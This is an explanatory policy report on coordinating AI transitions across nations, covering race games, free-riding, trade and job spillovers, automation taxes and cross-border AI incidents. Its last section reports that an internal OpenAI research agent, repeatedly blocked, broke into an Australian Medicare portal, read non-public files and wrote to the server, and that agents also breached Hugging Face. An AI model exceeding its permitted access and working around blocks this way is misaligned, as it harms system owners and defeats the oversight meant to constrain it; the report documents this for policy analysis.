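# Coordinating an AI-driven transition across nations when each country's changes affect the others

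## What coordinating a shared AI transition would involve

National governments decide how fast their countries develop and adopt artificial intelligence (AI), and under what rules. They approve data centres, pay for research, set safety requirements for developers and choose how much help to give workers whose jobs disappear. These choices also affect people in other countries, who have no vote on them. A government might attract AI firms by waiving safety tests, and gain jobs and tax revenue, while one of the untested systems fails in a hospital in another country. No authority has power over both countries to weigh one's gain against the other's loss, so governments that want a common policy have to agree on one.

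An AI transition is the period in which AI changes a country's economy, institutions and security enough that earlier policies no longer fit. Some countries may be well into it while their neighbours have barely started.

A spillover, or externality, is an effect of one country's choices on people elsewhere that the country does not fully take into account. Some spillovers are good. For example, a laboratory that publishes a way to catch dangerous behaviour in AI systems helps every country, but its own government will probably underfund the work because most of the benefit goes abroad. The best-studied bad spillover is climate change. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that a country emits too much because it ignores the harm to the rest of the world. In his model, the problem gets worse over time because heavy emissions today push other countries to emit less tomorrow,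 which gives each country another reason to emit. With AI, one country's haste may well make its rivals hurry too, so the lessons from climate apply only in part.

Very few countries make the AI choices that have the widest effects. Frontier AI, the most capable general systems currently available, comes mainly from the United States and China. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 50 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and 5 from South Korean ones. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The list is hand-picked, so these counts show a general pattern rather than a complete total. Compute, the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI, is even more concentrated. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI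 compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Far more countries use AI than develop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population used AI, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate was probably below 10%. A country whose firms barely use AI can still lose export orders to foreign firms that use it heavily, and can still be hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the two leaders in frontier models will not necessarily gain the most economically. Yet *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a few states take part actively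 and continuously in the main international efforts to govern AI. Most governments therefore have a stake in decisions they do not help to make.

### What there is to agree on

States could try to coordinate the pace of the transition, its rules, or the division of its gains and losses. Pace is how fast companies and governments build and deploy more capable systems. Rules are the conditions they must meet, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. The division covers who gets the revenue and the access to advanced systems, and who pays when something goes wrong.

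Governments can agree on one part of an AI transition and leave others unsettled. Two countries might agree on strict testing and still race to develop AI as fast as they can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), draws this distinction between rules that make development safer and direct limits on capability.

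In practice, though, pace and division are hard to separate. A freeze on development holds every country at its present rank, which suits the leader better than the country in second place. The second country may ask for a transfer in return, meaning money, technology or access that other countries give it so that the agreement leaves it better off. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that as long as cooperation produces a total gain, some set of payments exists that makes every country better off than it would be without cooperation. He is more worried about getting countries to keep the agreement afterwards.

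### Four levels of coordination

Coordination can range from a phone call to a shared laboratory, so it is easier to judge whether nations can coordinate if we split coordination into four levels, each more demanding than the one before.

At the lowest level of coordination, governments have to disclose information to each other but can otherwise carry on as before. For example, a national computer-security team that finds an AI agent breaking into power companies warns its counterparts abroad the same day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on this capacity by checking whether each belongs to an international emergency-response network, has signed an information-sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, and has joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. Some of this exists already. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an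 NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, agreed to share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. In 2024 many such institutes formed an international network.

Common minimum rules would mean a change in conduct. Every participating government might require developers to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and each country could set stricter rules. The laws need not be identical. In 2024 the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, committed to making their AI rules work together while accepting that the rules would differ, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the same view, on the condition that someone watches the gaps that open when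 developers build a system in one country and customers use it in another. Minimum rules are of little use if a developer can avoid them by moving to a neighboring country and selling back across the border.

Governments might go further and agree on a pace, for example by capping the compute that any developer may use to train a single model and raising the cap only together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement of this kind for AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The United States and China, perhaps with other countries, would start by monitoring AI developments, exchanging information and setting up secure channels between senior officials, and would turn this cooperation into a formal agreement only later.

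The most demanding level is a joint development programme, in which governments pool money, chips and researchers, build the most advanced systems together and share control of the result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a version of this, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Such a programme would coordinate the allies but leave out China, and might give it a reason to develop its own systems faster.

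The four questions are whether states can warn each other in time, keep to common minimum standards, slow down together, and build together. Success with warnings is weak evidence that governments could agree on a pace, because a state gives up little by sending a warning but could lose the lead by slowing down.

### Why an agreement has to enforce itself

A state takes on a legal duty only if it agrees to. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent, and Article 35 adds that the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The notable exception, in Article 38, is that a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law. Relying on this exception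 for AI would mean waiting for a custom to form while the technology continues to change.

Barrett points out that states are free not to sign a treaty, and that those that do sign may still break it because no third party can effectively force them to comply. The International Court of Justice can only put pressure on governments. In most cases a state can also give notice and leave. Businesses can rely on a court to enforce a contract, but a government can count on the other side to keep a treaty only as long as that side finds it worth keeping.

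This is why researchers discuss self-enforcing agreements, which each party finds it better to join and keep, even without an outside enforcer. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the theory of environmental treaties to infectious disease and describes one mechanism. Members of a coalition do more as it grows, so a country that joins benefits from the others' increased efforts, and a country that leaves suffers when they cut back. The coalition is internally stable when no member would gain by leaving.

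Joining a treaty and complying with it are separate decisions, and Barrett and Harstad disagree about which is harder to secure. Barrett argues that the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a threat strong enough to keep countries in will also deter smaller breaches, without further penalties. Harstad answers, in effect, that a state joins once but decides every day whether to comply, and that one that cheats benefits from the others' restraint until they notice. Barrett's argument depends on breaches being visible. That may be a fair assumption for ozone-depleting chemicals, but Harstad's concern looks more serious for an AI model trained inside a guarded building.

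### Three simple games

Whether each side will keep an agreement without outside enforcement depends on what each would do if there were no agreement. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, is useful here mostly because it requires people to state their assumptions.

Coordination is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes hopeless. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives two tests for identifying these cases. Both sides must prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, or there is no common gain. Each must also prefer racing alone to restraining alone, or restraint will happen without a treaty. A government convinced that safety testing is worthwhile whatever others do will test anyway, a situation Oye calls harmony. A government that prefers a race to mutual restraint, because it expects to win, has nothing to gain from a treaty on restraint, and better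 diplomacy will not change that. Oye calls this deadlock, and he warns analysts to rule out both situations before turning to more complex explanations.

An agreement could help in the situations between these extremes. In the tables below, each cell lists country A's payoff, then country B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither country can do better by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same.

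Suppose first that both countries must decide whether to race ahead with frontier AI or hold back for safety, and that a lone racer wins a large advantage. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each. That is the only stable outcome, even though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both restrained. Trust does not solve the problem, because a government that is certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing.

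Now change one number, so that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed system endangers the country that built it as well. The result is an assurance game, which Oye and others call the stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two stable outcomes here are mutual restraint and mutual racing. Which one occurs depends on what the countries expect of each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's average payoff is then 3*p* from restraint and *p* + 1 from racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Inspections, hotlines, or anything else that makes restraint by the other side more believable could be enough to raise both countries' payoffs from 1 to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same measures achieve nothing unless some penalty comes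 with them.

Researchers disagree about which of these tables fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game because it is so dangerous to the racers themselves.

Other disputes involve no temptation to cheat. Imagine that A and B each have a national standard for testing AI models, and that companies can sell in both markets only if the two countries use the same one. Each government would like the common standard to be its own:

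| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, because once the countries have settled on one, neither has a reason to leave it. But they disagree over which to choose, and that disagreement can leave both worse off. If the governments choose without talking, the only stable way for both to choose at random is for each to pick its own standard 60% of the time. They then match 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each, which is less than the 2 points either could have had by accepting the other's standard.

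The same two countries can face all these games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, maps capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the assurance game, and standard-setting to games like the one about testing standards. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) criticised treating every problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett criticises the opposite mistake of assuming that hard international problems will be easy because many others are easy coordination games. Both criticisms seem fair. A treaty on testing standards would be good news, but it would show very little about whether the same governments could agree to slow down.

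### Free-riding

Free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint or effort without contributing, becomes a greater difficulty when more than two countries are involved. Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 for safety research, and each payment is worth 0.3 to every country, including the payer. If all ten pay, each receives 3 in benefits and comes out 2 ahead. If one stops paying, it still receives 2.7 from the other nine payments and comes out 2.7 ahead. Every country has the same incentive to stop paying, and if they all act on it, the research doesn't get funded.

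Countries that sign a treaty can free-ride, as can those that refuse. Barrett shows that all the countries concerned can join a treaty and comply with it, yet still contribute too little because it demands so little of them.

A treaty can also change the payoffs. If the other parties can impose a penalty worth 2 on a lone racer, its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 4 to 2, which turns the game into the assurance game. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose parties threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Once enough others had joined, staying out was the worse choice. But penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, which makes the threat hard to believe. Barrett concludes from this that cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest, because only a stiff penalty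 would stop a country from free-riding there.

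## How one country's use of AI changes incomes and jobs abroad

Suppose a British bank closes its call centre in the Philippines and rents an AI system from an American company instead. The bank saves money and may pass some of the savings on to its customers, and the American company gains revenue. The call-centre workers lose their jobs, and the Philippine government loses the tax they paid. Other people in the Philippines may pay less for imported software or insurance because AI has cut the sellers' costs. The Philippines gains overall only if these savings are larger than its losses.

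These losses differ from pollution because when a price falls, the buyer gains what the seller loses, so the world as a whole may well be richer. A treaty that stopped the bank from switching would protect the call centre but hurt the bank's customers. The income effects of AI therefore mostly give governments a reason to bargain over compensation, and only a weak reason to slow down together. This argument is less convincing if the workers who lose their jobs never find new ones.

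### Cheaper imports and tougher competition

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), by a team of mostly OECD economists, provides the most detailed estimates of how gains from AI spread between countries through trade. It estimates how much AI could add to income per head over ten years in the OECD and G20 economies, working up from single tasks to whole countries.

For each sector in each country, they multiply three numbers:

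productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in the share of firms using AI

They set the gain per task at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. Experiments have found gains ranging from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. A task counts as exposed if AI could make it at least 50% faster. In the central scenario, which also counts tasks that need extra software built on top of a language model, between 30% and 60% of a country's tasks are exposed. Adoption means regular use in a firm's core business, a strict test that only about 4% of firms in the average OECD country currently pass. The central scenario assumes that AI will spread as computers and the internet did. Those reached about 40% of American firms ten years after they became easy to use.

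In a sector where half the tasks are exposed and adoption rises by 36 percentage points, productivity would rise by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.36, or 5.4%, over the decade. The estimates for actual sectors run from about 1% in manual industries such as farming and fishing to over 10% in finance and IT services, depending on the scenario.

In the second stage, the researchers add trade by feeding these gains into a model of 76 economies and the rest of the world, with 45 sectors in each, using 2019 data on who buys what from whom. In the model, a sector that becomes more productive charges less, so customers everywhere buy more from it and less from its rivals. Workers move to other sectors within their own country until supply equals demand in every market. The researchers then compare each country's real income before and after, and multiply the gain by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher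 productivity usually brings.

In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of income per head. After ten years, income per head would be between 1% and roughly 10% higher than it would be without AI. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of the range, and Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slower adoption and less capable AI, and 0.2 to 1.2 points with faster adoption.

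Cheaper imports make up as much as half of the total gain from AI in central and eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries. These savings can pass through several countries. For example, German drivers benefit when AI makes Turkish car factories more productive, and again when it makes the Chinese steel in those cars cheaper. But AI abroad also forces a country's own exporters to compete with lower prices. Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica lose part of their import gains this way, while countries that adopt AI quickly tend to take a little business from others.

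To estimate how much a country could gain from imports alone, Filippucci and colleagues assume that one country at a time does not use AI while all the others do. The median OECD country then gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year. It still benefits from cheaper imports, but its exporters become less competitive, which cancels nearly all of that benefit. The loss of competitiveness is worst for countries that specialise in the work AI changes most. The United Kingdom, with its large financial sector, and Israel, with its IT services, lose about 0.2 points a year from it. Norway and Australia are also vulnerable because buyers of oil and ore can easily switch to another country's.

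A government that restricted the use of AI while its trading partners kept using it would therefore give up almost everything it stood to gain. In the model, its people would fall behind but would not usually end up poorer than they are today.

Countries may also learn to use AI from their suppliers. A shop that buys from a warehouse run with AI may start using similar tools to manage its own stock. When the researchers assume that knowledge about AI spreads through trade about as strongly as knowledge reflected in patents, this effect makes little difference. When they make it about six times stronger, Mexico's gain triples, the gains of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica rise by 40% to 90%, and those of Greece and several central and eastern European countries rise by 30% to 40%. The stronger version deserves less weight because the researchers chose its strength so that AI adoption in Latin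 America would rise as much as in the EU countries that benefit least. That choice more or less guaranteed a large gain for Mexico.

Two other assumptions make the model's results more favorable to importing countries. The model assumes that employment stays constant, so a displaced worker always finds another job. Its estimates are therefore more useful on incomes than on jobs. It also leaves out the profits of AI companies, because it assumes that competition will pass the savings on to the firms that use AI.

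### Where the investment goes

AI might also change where investors put their money. If data centres and automated factories offer better returns in AI-rich countries, investors may build there instead of building a new factory in Vietnam. The investors would gain, and so would workers in the AI-rich countries whose skills complement the machines. Vietnamese workers would have less equipment and lower pay than if the factory had been built.

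Alonso and co-authors studied in 2022 how robots could produce a version of this divergence. *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), summarises the 2022 study as finding that better robots benefit advanced countries and can even reduce GDP in developing ones, especially if the robots replace unskilled workers. Unskilled labour is the most abundant resource in many poor countries, and machines that replace it make it less valuable.

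In the IMF team's own model, by contrast, AI does not on balance drain capital from poorer countries. AI greatly raises productivity in American services that rarely cross borders, such as healthcare and education. Those services become cheaper, the dollar loses value in real terms, and American exports rise. AI investment also draws money into the country, but the export effect is larger, so the current account improves, meaning that the United States lends more to the rest of the world or borrows less from it. This result depends on American hospitals and schools becoming much more productive, which is a strong assumption.

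### Why the estimates differ

Cerutti and colleagues divide the world into a few large regions and give each an AI productivity boost. The size of the boost depends on how exposed the region's jobs are, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it can get hold of the technology. Their baseline assumes full access for everyone. After ten years, AI has raised GDP by the following percentages:

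| Region | High-productivity scenario | Low-productivity scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The two columns differ because they assume different productivity gains from AI. Economists using the same basic method have estimated the ten-year gain at as little as 0.7% (Daron Acemoglu) and as much as 6.8% (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel), and the IMF team chose two values in between. The gains also differ between countries. In this table, the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, while in the OECD paper the top country gains more than nine times as much as the bottom one.

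Most of that difference probably comes from how each team measures a country's ability to use AI. The IMF's preparedness scores for these regions range from 0.35 to 0.77, so preparedness alone can make one region's gain only about 2.2 times another's. The OECD paper starts from the share of firms using AI intensively, which is about 35 times as high in Ireland (7%) as in Mexico (0.2%). It then assumes that laggards follow the same path as leaders but later, which widens the gap in percentage points over the next ten years. In the paper's estimates, if every country used AI as much as the United States, the smallest gain in any country would rise from 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

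China shows how fragile these rankings are. The IMF team puts it below the advanced economies because so many of its people work in manufacturing. Filippucci and colleagues put China and India among the largest winners, at 0.4 to 1 point a year across their scenarios, but only after mostly relying on surveys of AI adoption instead of their own method. The method predicts very low adoption in both countries, whereas several surveys suggest adoption there is about 50% higher than in the United States.

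The World Bank's *World Development Report* of August 2026 sounds more hopeful about poorer countries. AI could raise the productivity of jobs by 16.2% in developing countries and 18.7% in advanced ones, as Fitzgerald reported in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*. These are potential gains, and a country may fall far short of them. The Bank warns that developing countries will fall behind unless they build the foundations for using AI.

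For poorer countries, raising productivity may be harder than getting access to AI. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, find that countries have closed gaps in capital and schooling more readily than gaps in productivity. Based on past patterns, the expected time to leave the lowest-productivity group is about 65 years for an economy with human capital below a certain threshold, and about 25 years for one above it. AI might shorten that time by making it easier to learn and adapt, or it might widen the gap by mainly helping people and firms that are already skilled. The evidence so far leans towards the second, at least within poorer countries. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used data on how people use Anthropic's AI, collected in five waves from January 2025 to February 2026. They value the time AI now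 saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, virtually all of the value they measured came from a small group of professionals, while in rich countries it was spread much more widely.

Fan and Nguyen's work is based on observed use, but neither it nor any of the projections above measures how one country's use of AI affects workers in another. The closest this research comes to observing a cross-border effect is a 2019 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, cited in the OECD paper, which found that machine translation increased international trade on a large digital platform. That effect is good for exporters, but the study covers only one setting. Computers and the internet are an older precedent for uneven gains between countries. They added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, and much less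 in Europe, where firms adopted them more slowly. It is therefore reasonable to expect uneven gains from AI, but the exact figures in the projections are not very reliable.

### Countries that sell services and rent AI

The large trade models mostly leave out cases like the call centre in the Philippines. Filippucci and colleagues mention that companies may use AI to bring customer service home, but do not include this in their estimates. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) comes closer to this case by modelling a small country that buys all its AI agents (systems that carry out whole pieces of work) from foreign companies.

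The country has three kinds of business. Some produce goods and services that can be sold abroad. Others, such as accountancy firms, serve local customers but can hand part of their work to AI agents. The rest, such as care providers, need people for all of their work. Workers who lose one job look for another, and wages fall to a floor below which people would rather not work. After that, some people have no paid work. The country can't borrow to pay for its agents, so its exports have to pay for them.

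Suppose an accountancy firm replaces work that cost 100 in local wages with a foreign AI agent that costs 55. The firm saves 45, but the other 55, which used to be income for someone in the country, now goes abroad. The country still gains if the former bookkeeper finds other work worth more than 55, but loses if wages are already as low as they can go and there is no other work.

Levy Yeyati shows that once wages reach the floor, any further use of foreign AI agents in local services lowers national income, as long as the price of agents stays the same. Output measured at constant prices can also fall, depending on how the firm and its supplier split the saving. However cheap agents are to run, output falls if the supplier's bargaining share is above about 0.15 with Brazil's economic structure, or about 0.17 with Mexico's. The thresholds are much higher for exporters, at about 0.66 in Brazil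 and 0.45 in Mexico, because a firm that cuts its costs can sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for its agents.

How much more the country would have to produce for export follows from a short formula. If it starts with no agents, the output of tradable goods and services must grow by this factor to keep national income from falling:

(1 + *g* × *b* × *m*) / (1 − *c* × *n*)

Here *g* is household spending on local services divided by spending on tradable ones, *b* and *c* are the shares of revenue that pay for work in the local and tradable sectors, and *m* and *n* are the shares of that work done by agents. For Brazil, *g* is 0.97, *b* is 0.49 and *c* is 0.58. If agents do a quarter of the work in local services and none in tradables, the factor is 1.12, so tradable output has to rise by 12%. If they also do a quarter of the work in tradables, it has to rise by 31%, because more of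 the export revenue goes to the supplier. Cheaper production should help exporters reach that target, but they may not reach it.

A drop in national income does not always lower living standards, because AI agents can make local services cheap enough that people consume more.

The more immediate threat to a call centre is a fall in the price of what it sells. If an AI agent can handle a customer's complaint for 50 cents, a human competitor can't charge much more than that for the same quality, so customers abroad pay less. Levy Yeyati tests the effect of export prices falling by a quarter or by half. Under his assumptions, once wages are at the floor, each 1% fall in the export price cuts national income by about 2.4% in the Brazilian version and 1.3% in the Mexican one, because exporters produce less and earn less on each sale.

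These numbers are not forecasts, because the economic structures come from 2014 accounts, the price falls are hypothetical, and the export sector includes farms and factories as well as services. The result for local services also depends on the wage floor. With full employment and unchanged skills, a small step towards cheaper agents raises the country's output in this model too. Much of the contrast with the OECD paper therefore depends on whether people who lose their jobs find new ones and how much of the saving the AI companies keep. Neither question is settled, and the answer to the first will surely vary by country.

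### Depending on a foreign supplier

A country can also become dependent on its AI supplier. In Levy Yeyati's model, the price of an agent lies between the supplier's cost of running it and the buyer's cost of going back to human workers. If running the agent costs 10, human work costs 100, and the two sides split the difference equally, the price is 55. Suppose that a few years later local firms have stopped training bookkeepers, and human work of the same quality would cost 140. The price then rises to 75 when the contract is renewed, even though the agent costs no more to run.

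No single firm can prevent this, because each is too small to maintain the country's pool of trained bookkeepers. Each firm therefore takes the cheap agent, and they all face the higher price later. The supplier and the government that taxes it gain. A rival supplier would limit the damage, since no firm would pay 75 if it could switch to another agent for 60. Free models that firms can run on their own computers could have the same effect if they are good enough.

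A foreign government could also cut off access to AI, perhaps for security reasons. Cerutti and colleagues model a mild form of this, in which AI raises productivity only half as much as it otherwise would in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Their GDP gain after ten years is about one percentage point smaller on average, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging economies lose more than low-income countries because they would have used the technology more.

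The IMF scenario describes countries that never get full access. A sudden cut-off would probably hurt in a different way, because a firm that has already dismissed its bookkeepers and then loses its agent may be worse off than one that never had the agent. This gives governments a reason to keep some capacity at home even when renting is cheaper, much as many countries keep an emergency stock of oil.

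### Taxes when the work can move

When an AI agent from a foreign supplier replaces a local worker, the worker's government loses income and payroll tax and may have to start paying benefits. The supplier books its profit in another country, which can tax it. The global minimum tax sets a minimum rate on large companies' profits, but it does not replace the revenue the worker's government lost.

A government could tax the purchase of foreign agents instead. Under Levy Yeyati's pricing rule, a 10% tax in the bookkeeping example raises the local firm's total cost only from 55 to 55.5. The supplier receives about 50.5 and the government about 5, so the supplier bears most of the tax. But the tax saves no jobs, since 55.5 is still far below 100. And a supplier with many other customers might refuse to lower its price for a small country.

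Saving jobs would take a much larger tax. One argument for such a tax, from *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), is that workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce firms' sales. Suppose a task costs 100 in wages or 30 with AI, so a firm saves 70 by automating it. The worker used to spend half of the wage on this industry's products, and new work or benefits replace only 30% of the lost pay. The industry then loses 35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses only 3.5 of that, and the other nine together lose 31.5.

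Every firm faces the same calculation, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and all automate too much, even if they can foresee the result. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms eventually stop, but with these numbers they automate almost twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that retraining and giving workers shares only reduce the problem, while a universal basic income and taxes on profits leave the incentive to automate unchanged. A tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other firms, here 31.5, would solve the problem. The model makes the strong assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem persists when some of the profits flow back.

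The basic model has no national borders, and adding one makes the tax much harder to get right. Suppose five of the ten firms are in country A and five are in country B, and all ten sell in both countries. Each country's firms bear half of the 35 in lost sales. If each government cares only about its own firms, it will count 17.5, subtract the 3.5 that the automating firm already takes into account, and set a tax of 14. That is less than half the tax that would be best for the two countries together, so the loss is a spillover in the strict sense.

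If Country A charged the full 31.5 anyway, firms in B would automate as before, because in this model a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. A firm in A could also avoid the tax by closing its local office, having a foreign subsidiary do the work with AI, and importing the results. It would still save up to 70 a task. Country A would then lose the job and the tax revenue, and automation worldwide would not fall.

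A border adjustment is meant to stop this. Country A would charge the same 31.5 on every automated task that goes into an imported service, and refund the tax on services its own firms export. Moving the office abroad would then save nothing on sales to customers in A. The refund would keep A's exporters competitive, but it would also let them automate all their export work untaxed, so the tax would not protect the people who do that work. Without the refund, those workers might lose their jobs to foreign competitors instead.

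The tax would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can weigh steel and inspectors can estimate the emissions of the plant that made it, but an insurance claim processed abroad arrives as a file that looks much the same whether a person or an AI handled it. The office that processed it has a strong incentive to say a person did. Country A could instead charge a flat rate on all imported services of that kind, but a call centre in the Philippines that still employs people would then be taxed for automation it hasn't carried out. An accurate charge would give the same call centre an advantage over its automated rivals. The workers with most to lose from a badly designed tax are therefore outside the country that sets it. If A and B charged the same rate, firms would have no tax reason to move work between them, and A would need to check only services from other countries.

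## How AI accidents and misuse cross borders

When a call centre loses business, someone else makes a matching gain, but nobody does when an AI system breaks into a foreign government's website. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to work together to prevent this kind of harm.

Harm from AI accidents and misuse can reach another country in three ways. A developer may lose control of an internet-connected system, which may then act on computers abroad. Someone in one country may use AI to attack or defraud people in another. Or a developer may publish a model, or the knowledge needed to build one, and people elsewhere may use it where the rules of the developer's country don't apply.

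### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal AI agent at OpenAI, an American company, accessed Australian government computers. OpenAI had assigned it to research public spending on medicine. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked but found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to the server. The portal holds aggregate figures such as total spending, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

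Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the breach to 18 June. *Information Age*, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, puts it before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Its timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is based on government emails and text messages.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low, and Prime Minister Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

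The news therefore took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government. A prompt email in August would have come too late to protect the files, but Australia could have closed the hole about a month sooner.

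On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He also said staff had treated the breach as a matter for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By the hearing, OpenAI had changed its practice and had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

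### What Australia could not do

Australia had little chance of preventing the breach by regulating AI products. An American company was running the unreleased model for its own purposes, without the safeguards that public models usually have. A rule requiring developers to test models before selling them in Australia would not have applied, because nobody was selling it.

The government could have protected the portal better. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes it as a legacy system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a newer platform. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, which is official advice to agencies, warns that frontier AI makes old systems and known weaknesses more dangerous. A government can fix these without a treaty, and doing so helps protect against criminals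 as well as runaway agents.

Australia depended almost entirely on OpenAI to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. Australian investigators can examine their own servers, but only the developer has the full record of what its agents did. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search that record. Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none.

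The government's early account needed correcting. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

Australia also could not compel OpenAI to report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government expects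 to introduce the bill in 2027.

The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that Australia's proposed AI safety and security duties would cover frontier AI companies that wish to operate there. Access to the Australian market should therefore give the government leverage over OpenAI, which wants Australian customers, but a foreign developer with no business in the country could ignore the law. Some Australian security agencies want leading companies to train models in the country to give the government "access and influence" over them.

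### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed a much larger breach. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

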